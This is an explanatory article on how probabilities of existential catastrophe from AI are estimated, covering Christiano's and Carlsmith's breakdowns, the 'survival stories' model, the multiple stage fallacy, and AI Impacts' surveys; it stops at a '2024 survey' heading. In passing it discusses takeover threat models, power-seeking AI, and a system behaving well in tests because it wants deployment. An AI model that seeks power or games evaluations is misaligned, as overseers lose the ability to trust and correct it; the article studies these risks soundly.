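# Estimates of existential risk from AI: how they are made, how expected coordination changes them, and how to report them

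## What a probability of AI catastrophe refers to

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the ways this could happen by cause. People may use AI deliberately to do harm (misuse), AI systems may pursue goals that their developers did not intend (misalignment), or the spread of AI through economies and governments may cause people to lose control over events without anyone intending it (systemic risk). No such catastrophe has happened yet, and researchers disagree about whether one could, but many of them still state a probability.

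These probabilities vary widely. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in April 2024 the chance was below 0.01 percent, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in September 2025 of a 25 percent chance "that things go really, really badly". The physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90 percent in April 2025, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given estimates of 99.9 percent and higher. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

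Part of this spread comes from disagreement about how AI will turn out, and part comes from people answering different questions. Things could go "really, really badly" in many ways that leave most people alive, so extinction within ten years is a much narrower event. One person can also give two numbers for the same event. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put his independent impression above 50 percent and his all-things-considered estimate, which gives weight to what other people think, at 10 to 20 percent.

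The common name for such a number is P(doom), where "P" means "the probability of". The term seems to come from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members took an early interest in AI risk. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public. Critics object that the term doesn't specify what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions. Some suspect that people use it mainly to signal which group they belong to.

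### The outcomes

Existential catastrophe is the broadest outcome in use. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under this definition, a catastrophe is existential because of the future humanity loses, whatever the number of deaths. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered, so Grey and Segerie would class a disaster of that sort as catastrophic and reserve "existential" for permanent losses to humanity.

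Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential catastrophe into three endpoints. In human extinction, no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and every realistic way of regaining it, though people could still be numerous, healthy and rich. Delegating decisions to machines is not enough to count as permanent disempowerment, because people do this all the time and can usually take the decisions back. An argument that AI could wreck the world's institutions is not enough to establish extinction, because populations are scattered and adaptable, and the argument must still explain how the last survivors would die.

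AI takeover, by contrast, means that AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. Humans might then all die, live on without power, or in principle even do well. An existential catastrophe can also happen without a takeover, since a human dictator could use obedient AI systems to make a tyranny permanent. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a forecasting exercise based on historical comparisons, treats extinction as narrower than existential risk and takeover as broader.

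Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person can't think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe. They could think takeover is more or less likely than either.

The probability also depends on how much loss counts as "drastic". Suppose AI systems claim the billions of galaxies that a spacefaring humanity might have reached, but leave people to live comfortably in the Solar System for good. On a strict reading this is an existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost nearly all of its potential, but many people would not call it doom. Someone who expects this future could consistently give 20 percent for "doom" and more than 90 percent for existential catastrophe, and a listener who heard only the 20 percent would be misled about how much loss that person expects.

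### What kind of number it is

Every probability of AI catastrophe is what philosophers call a credence, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. If someone on the way to work is 80 percent sure of having locked the front door, the door is already either locked or unlocked, and the 80 percent describes the person's confidence that it is locked. An insurer's estimate that a house has a one in several hundred chance of catching fire each year is instead a frequency, based on records of many houses. No one can calculate such a frequency for AI catastrophe, because there are no records of past civilizations that built advanced AI.

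People also express credences as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3, and a 90 percent chance is 9 to 1. Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent is 999 to 1, and LeCun's 0.01 percent is 1 to 9,999.

### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, found that people kept misreading the numbers he gave in interviews. His April 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", answered several versions of the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

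| Outcome | Christiano's probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later on |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover; 9% through other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without takeover; 15% other ways |

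*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that charts his figures, shows how the 22 and the 20 percent arise. Both figures include the 11 percent for deaths through takeover, so their sum of 42 percent counts that 11 percent twice. Subtracting it once leaves 31 percent for "takeover or mass death, or both". According to the post, the other 15 points, which bring the total to 46 percent, come from futures in which neither happens but people go wrong in some other way during a period of very fast technological change. They drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments that they cannot undo.

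More than half of Christiano's total (26 of the 46 points) comes from futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. The press reported that spring that he gave a 50 percent chance of "doom". That is close to the figure for his widest category, but more than double his figures for takeover and mass death. None of the three is a probability of extinction. The mass death figure is for "most humans" dying, by which he meant more than half.

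Christiano's figures only roughly imply that a takeover has a 50 percent chance (11 divided by 22) of killing most people. As a reader pointed out, the 11 percent covers only deaths within ten years, while the 22 percent includes takeovers "some day further down the line". Christiano answered that nearly all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough for the distinction to matter. He told readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might give 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. He did not recommend deferring to any of them, including the 15 percent, which was the only one that had much to do with his job.

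### By when

A driver with a 2 percent chance of an accident each year has a 45 percent chance of at least one in thirty years (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). If two people each quoted one of these figures without its time period, they would appear to disagree about the risk, even though both figures describe the same driver.

People who estimate the risk from AI use different periods, such as a decade, the years to 2050, or the rest of the century, and some give no date. Christiano's 46 percent covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so a person who expects that to happen in 2045 could accept his figure and still think a catastrophe before 2045 very unlikely.

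Comparing a dated estimate with an undated one can also reveal disagreements that the headline figures hide. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said in August 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12 percent and that he gave at least 9 percent to extinction by 2050. If all of that extinction risk comes from AI, then extinction by 2050 makes up about three quarters or more of his P(doom). For Christiano, extinction's share can hardly exceed 43 percent (20 divided by 46), and it is probably a good deal lower, because his 20 percent includes disasters with many survivors. So on that assumption, Buterin thinks a bad outcome is more likely to mean extinction than Christiano does, even though Christiano's total is almost four times as high.

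### Given what

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. For example, a commuter might have a 90 percent chance of missing the train after oversleeping and a 5 percent chance otherwise. If the commuter oversleeps one morning in ten, the unconditional chance of missing the train is the average of these two conditional probabilities, weighted by how often each case arises, which is 13.5 percent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). The commuter can therefore correctly say both "I'll probably catch the train" and "I'll almost certainly miss it if I oversleep."

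Conditional probabilities also let people combine estimates, since the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. In 2026 a commenter on an online forum asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave a probability of about 35 percent for AI takeover in that period. About what would happen to people afterward, he said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt guesses that, if misaligned AI takes over, extinction is around 25 percent likely and about half of the people now living would die in expectation. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.25 gives a probability of roughly 9 percent for takeover followed by extinction.

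The 9 percent is the chance that AI systems take over within ten years and that humanity dies out as a result within 300 years of the takeover, which is not what the commenter asked about. The 300-year limit is Greenblatt's. He imagines that most of the deaths would come in the first few years but that the last people might survive much longer. On these numbers, the chance of extinction within the ten years must be lower than 9 percent. The chance of extinction from AI at any time could be higher, because the 9 percent leaves out later takeovers and extinction without a takeover.

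Greenblatt's total of around 25 percent combines 15 percent for extinction through industrial growth, about 4 points for AIs that actively want people dead, and about 5 for killing during the takeover itself. To reach the 15 percent, he reasons that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth on a scale that boils the oceans or dismantles the planet. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. A very slight motive might therefore be enough, whether the AI itself cares a little or some other party gives it an incentive. He puts the chance of such a motive at perhaps 85 percent, and the chance that it fails to help (because the AI is impatient, say, or locked in a race with rival AIs)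 at about 20 percent. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that a motive exists and is enough to save people. He arrives at the 15 percent after some further adjustments.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" about people. One reader who replied to the post accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. By Greenblatt's reasoning, people die if the AI has no such motive, so extinction given takeover would then be at least 85 percent likely. With Shlegeris's 35 percent chance of takeover unchanged, the extinction risk would be about 30 percent instead of 9. Greenblatt doubts that the difference should alter what anyone does, because a takeover that spares everyone would still leave humans disempowered and probably make the future much worse.

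Another condition, which is easier to overlook, is whether the number allows for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano's figures are unconditional, and he confirmed that they include the expectation that "we will do our best". When a reader asked him to suppose that nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, he raised his estimate for takeover by systems that humans build from 15 percent to about 50 percent. He wasn't sure the supposition made sense, since it is hard to say where a company's voluntary precautions end and regulation begins.

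## Estimates built from arguments, step by step

The 9 percent chance of takeover followed by extinction came from multiplying two numbers. Many people build their whole estimate this way. They list the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the calculation is

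P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The equation is a theorem of probability, but an estimate can still go wrong in the choice of steps and in the numbers for the later steps. To give those numbers, people have to imagine a world where several things they may think unlikely have already happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers only catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems with faulty objectives seek power and humans fail to stop them. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power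 over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
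| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

The 65 percent for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. A reader who now thinks such systems are certain to be feasible before 2070 can use 100 percent, which raises the product to 7.9 percent. Carlsmith assigns 80 percent to premise 2 because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The remaining 20 percent mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems do those tasks instead.

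Premise 3 is harder for him to assess. He expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that is. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests might catch many bad systems before release. But a system could behave well in tests because it wants to be deployed, and competition could push developers to release systems they know are risky.

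The next two probabilities depend on how people respond to problems. If the first three premises are true, developers are probably building systems that would misbehave and that are tempting to use anyway, so Carlsmith thinks a serious failure becomes much more likely. He puts premise 4 no higher than 65 percent because smaller incidents would probably come first and give people time to react, and because everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. His pessimism about international coordination raises the estimate, so it is partly a political forecast. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Losing control of the world would be far worse, and he gives a 40 percent chance that failures on the first scale would lead to it.

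The last two columns of the table, which are not Carlsmith's, show the result for someone who shares his reasoning but rates each of the first five premises ten points lower or higher. The two results differ by a factor of almost seven, even though it would be hard to defend 65 percent against 55 or 75. A ten-point change matters most for the premises with the lowest probabilities. Raising one premise from 40 to 50 percent multiplies the product by 1.25, while raising another from 80 to 90 multiplies it by 1.125. Someone who found all six premises 90 percent likely would reach 53 percent.

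Carlsmith's low-end and high-end values for the premises gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He didn't give new numbers for the premises, but raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would be more than enough to produce that total.

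Carlsmith also regards the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The calculation leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to do harm.

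### Catastrophe as the failure of every safeguard

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. The three philosophers describe four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
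- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

On this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves humanity. The chance of destruction is the chance that technical plateau fails, times the chance that cultural plateau fails given that technical plateau has failed, and so on for the other two. They calculate this chance for several invented characters. In the table, each safeguard's chance of working assumes that those to its left have failed.

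| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each safeguard. Because these differences multiply, they differ by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is 99.99 percent for the optimist and 34 percent for the pessimist, a factor of about three. A sixth character gives every safeguard a 5 to 25 percent chance of working. The paper puts the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24 to 81 percent,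 but the lower end should be 32 percent (0.75⁴).

None of these rows is the philosophers' own estimate. They claim only that the chance of destruction is significant, for example "at least 5%", because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Suppose someone sees an 80 percent chance that at least one of the two plateaus holds, which leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total chance of destruction down to 5 percent, there must then be at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works.

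They reject the strong optimist's numbers because each safeguard faces a serious problem:

- Rapid progress, and the money and talent going into AI, count against a technical plateau.
- A ban would have to hold across the whole world, although each country and company would gain by continuing.
- Humans and AI systems may compete for scarce resources, and humans plan to control the AI systems, so alignment has to overcome a conflict of goals.
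- Every method of oversight has a weak point somewhere, such as a supervisor who misses something or a shutdown switch that fails.

Much of Cappelen and colleagues' pessimism about oversight depends on the time span they consider, a few thousand years. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4 percent between 2026 and 2070, but 63 percent over a thousand years. They appeal to the long time span again when they defend their doubts about alignment against critics, pointing out that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe.

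The paper also defines destruction differently from how Carlsmith defines catastrophe. Its definition includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, which Carlsmith would very probably count as a catastrophe. So his 5 percent and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent are estimates for different outcomes over very different periods, even though the numbers are close.

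The two calculations have the same form. "Technical plateau fails" is close to Carlsmith's premise 1, and he rewrote his six premises as six ways for things to turn out fine. But the lists are likely to leave out different things. Carlsmith sets out one route to catastrophe, so the true risk is higher than his product if there are others. Cappelen and colleagues set out the routes to survival, and any they missed would make the true risk lower than their estimate.

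They mention edge cases, such as luck or hostile AI systems that are too busy fighting one another to destroy humanity, and suggest that readers could add a safeguard for "other survival stories". If that safeguard had a 20 percent chance of working, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25 to 5 percent.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Splitting an event into steps can also bias the estimate even when the list of steps is complete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early proponent of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, described this problem in a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave Trump roughly an even chance at each stage and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump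 won the nomination.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, which would make some items on the list unnecessary. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely. A skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more stages.

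The first mistake can make an estimate far too low. One forum commenter illustrated it with a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is one in three, because the first bean reveals the color of the rest. Someone who multiplies one third by itself a hundred times gets practically zero.

Steps toward an AI catastrophe could be linked in a similar way, though less tightly. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with an even chance of each. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe is 90 percent likely, and if it is easy, each is 10 percent likely. The chance of all three steps happening is 36.5 percent, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. Each step has a 50 percent chance when considered separately, so multiplying the three separate chances would give only 12.5 percent. That is too low because once the first step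 has happened, alignment is probably hard, which makes the second step 82 percent likely. After both, the third is 89 percent likely.

Numbers like 82 and 89 percent can look overconfident to someone who hasn't considered what the earlier steps would reveal. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the same idea, illustrates this with Trump's 2016 campaign. In late March, prediction markets gave him about a 75 percent chance of the nomination, which would fit roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. Without the markets, many people would have objected to figures that high.

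Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection in a review of Carlsmith's report. The report already lists much the same three biases. Carlsmith concedes the point about other routes, which is why he calls his number a lower bound. He also raises his probability for premise 4 "a lot" on the assumption that premises 2 and 3 are true, so he doesn't treat the steps as independent. Whether raising it to 65 percent is enough depends on how strongly those premises should change a person's view of premise 4, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

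His main defense is that the alternatives have problems too. Someone who guesses the final probability directly, or uses very few premises, may overlook how many things have to go wrong, and some events do need many conditions. As a check, he cut his argument to three premises and gave them 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. He admits the check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. A better test would give the short and long versions to different people who had seen neither.

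Yudkowsky goes further and advises people not to use the method at all. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* he claims never to have used it. He is harshest about a post in which the blogger Jeff Kaufman multiplied probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), agreeing that people can go wrong by misusing the method.

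Another forum commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the multiplication rule itself is false. The commenter thought the real errors were treating optional steps as necessary and estimating the probabilities of later steps without updating on the earlier ones. Both errors can be corrected without giving up the method, though correcting the second takes imagination as well as care.

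A list of alternative routes to catastrophe can also distort an estimate, by pushing it up. A forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes this mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 5 percent. The chance that at least one happens is then about 40 percent. If the true figure for each were 1 percent, the total would be just under 10 percent.

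The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith with a different set of claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith has no separate premise for this. Adding one should not change the final probability, because a good estimator would raise the later probabilities to compensate. Yudkowsky worries that people wouldn't raise them enough.

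### Bates's simulation

A single number for each premise also hides how unsure people are about it. In his 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk", Alex Bates tried to keep that uncertainty in the calculation. He wrote the essay for a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted people to challenge its own estimates of AI risk. Bates asked members of the online community that discusses AI risk about the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's, then used a computer to combine randomly drawn answers into many artificial forecasts.

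In 33.2 percent of the forecasts, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 1 percent, and in 7.6 percent it was above 35 percent. Bates read these shares as the chances that humanity is in a low-risk world or a high-risk one. His headline figure for the overall risk was 1.6 percent.

That figure depends on the kind of average Bates chose. He took the geometric mean of the odds, which very low forecasts pull down sharply. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is 9.65 percent. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the prize, argued that only the ordinary average gives the odds at which a person should bet.

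Suppose a bet has either a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of winning, and the two are equally likely. Its overall chance of winning is 25 percent, so it is worth taking if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a chance of only about 9 percent, and anyone who relied on that figure would turn the bet down.

The objection is good if the forecasts represent possible worlds, as Bates said they did. Averaging the odds makes more sense for combining several forecasters' opinions, which is closer to what a survey does. The choice of average mattered for the prize because the ordinary average was close to the Future Fund's existing estimate of around 9 percent by 2100. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for his average, and that the spread was the important result and no single figure could replace it.

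The meaning of the spread is also open to question. The commenter described a 10 percent chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns. One person could describe this as an even chance of facing a 1 percent risk or a 19 percent risk. Another could describe it as a 10 percent chance of facing a 99.1 percent risk and a 90 percent chance of facing a 0.1 percent risk. Both descriptions can fit the same draw, depending on where one divides the first stage from the second.

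The finding that a third of possible worlds are nearly safe is informative only if the respondents' disagreements reflect real differences between those worlds. If some respondents are mistaken about how hard alignment is, many of the low or high forecasts may just reflect their mistakes. Carlsmith also tried sampling the probabilities of his premises from ranges, but warned that this misses some of the correlations between them.

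### One estimate, a year apart

The most detailed record of how such a number can change comes from an author on the Effective Altruism Forum, who in June 2025 had just had a live debate with Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates. Shapira had listed eleven claims and argued that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of them. His argument has the same structure as the survival stories, with almost three times as many layers.

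The author went through the claims in turn, assigning a probability of 15 percent to "AGI isn't coming soon" (with 2040 as the cutoff), 30 percent to the claim that intelligence yields moral goodness, and 1 percent to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would spare people. The author merged one claim into another, left out the last as mostly irrelevant, and combined the rest in a flowchart, which gave an estimate of 37.5 percent. The author described one input, an 80 percent chance that aligned superintelligence would lead to a good future, as "based on nothing but vibes".

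The author called the 37.5 percent an "inside view", meaning the result of the argument alone, and thought it far too high. Three multipliers brought it down:

- 0.75, because past predictions of humanity's doom had been wrong.
- 0.2, because superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) thought the risk was tiny.
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried.

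Together, the adjustments cut the estimate from 37.5 percent to 3.38 percent, a factor of eleven. The author called them Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, whereas a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. Applied to the odds, the same factors would have reduced 37.5 percent to about 5 percent. One reader pointed out that the adjustments influenced the result much more than the eleven claims did.

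A year later the author published a new estimate of 17.42 percent. The inside view rose only to 42.22 percent, and not every change was toward pessimism. After a series of alarming but limited AI incidents got the attention of companies and governments, the author raised the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AI from 20 to 30 percent. The adjustments changed much more. The author dropped the multipliers for failed prophecies and for insiders' lack of worry; many insiders were by then openly worried. The author also replaced the superforecaster multiplier with a weighted average of the superforecasters' figure of 0.88 percent (60 percent of the weight) and the inside view (40 percent).

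Nearly all of the increase came from a decision about how much to trust other people, as the author acknowledged. The old inside view would have given 15.5 percent with the new average, while the new inside view would have given 3.8 percent with the old multipliers.

The new average also combines estimates of two different events. The superforecasters' 0.88 percent was for an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the author's inside view was for doom. The author called the 60 percent weight largely arbitrary and mentioned a logarithmic adjustment as another option. Bates's kind of average, with the same weights, would have given about 5 percent.

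## What surveys of researchers and safety specialists find

The forum author's estimate depended heavily on how much to trust other people's opinions. Surveys are the most direct way to find out those opinions, but they rarely collect the reasoning behind an answer. Readers therefore have to judge the numbers by who answered and exactly what they were asked.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest-running series of surveys, polling AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 round. AI Impacts invited every author it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part, 15 percent of those contacted.

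Nearly all of them answered two questions about extreme outcomes. In the first, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person received one of three wordings of this question at random.

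| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 10 percent in the third row is odd because it is higher than the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way those advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves.

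Rounding explains most of the gap. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5 or 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of the respondents give 10 percent or more. With the general wording, 47 percent of respondents did so, compared with 51 percent with the wording about control. A difference of four points between groups of this size could be due to chance.

Rounding can also hide a real change. On the question about "extremely bad" effects, the median was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the share of people who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

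### The median and the mean

For the general wording, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers to this wording ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and from 0 to 70 percent with the highest and lowest 5 percent each removed.

Five people who answered 1, 1, 5, 15 and 59 percent would have the same median and mean as the researchers. If the most worried of the five answered 99 percent instead, the mean would rise from 16.2 to 24.2 percent, but the median would stay at 5 percent because it is the middle answer. The mean therefore depends partly on how worried the most worried people are.

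The median AI researcher put the risk at 5 percent, while the mean estimate was 16 percent. Which figure better combines many opinions into one depends on the pooling rule. A journalist could correctly report either, but a reader who sees only one will not learn that a few researchers are close to certain of catastrophe and many think it almost impossible. Individual researchers were often uncertain too. Of the respondents, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

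### Effects of wording

The same people gave a mean of 9 percent for "extremely bad" effects and 16.2 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment in the general wording. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad and its question assumes that very powerful AI exists. Perhaps the first figure was lower because dividing 100 percent among five outcomes reminded people of the other four.

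Wording has a larger effect on forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses this 69-year gap as its example of how much wording can matter in expert surveys.

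The most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite comes from a different study, of college graduates. Some graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million.

If AI researchers respond the same way, a "5 percent" might stand for something far smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods argues that this is unlikely. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI had presumably had more practice with small probabilities, yet their answers were similar to those of other researchers or somewhat higher.

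This deals with people who round a tiny number up. It is less convincing for people who had no settled credence before the survey and formed one from the numbers it showed them, because neither the 5 percent nor the one in a million is their "real" answer.

### Who answers

A 15 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for bias in principle. If 47 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, they make up only about 7 percent of everyone AI Impacts contacted. Anywhere from none to all of the 85 percent who didn't respond could share that view, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 92 percent.

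In practice it is unlikely to be near either end. AI Impacts paid participants $50, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only 10 percent said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5 percent among people who had given the subject little or no thought, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that figure.

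Some of the biases AI Impacts could measure would make the survey's numbers too low. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates, at the median, for the risk of extinction or disempowerment.

A boycott by skeptics is harder to rule out. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and only twelve did. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks this could apply to at most about a tenth of non-respondents, too few to matter much.

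A rough calculation can check this. On the question about "extremely bad" effects, 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent. Suppose a tenth of the non-respondents are boycotters who would all have given less than 5 percent, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part. Then about 53 percent of the whole group would give at least 5 percent, and the median would not fall below that figure. If two in twelve non-respondents were boycotters, the share would be just under 50 percent and the median would fall below 5 percent. Twelve explanations are far too few to show which proportion of boycotters is closer to the truth, but the 5 percent median is less secure than AI Impacts suggests.

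Selection also happens earlier, when people decide whether to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to be disastrous may decide not to build it. But optimism about what AI will be able to do could also make someone more worried, so it isn't obvious whether this selection raises or lowers estimates of catastrophe.

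### The 2024 survey

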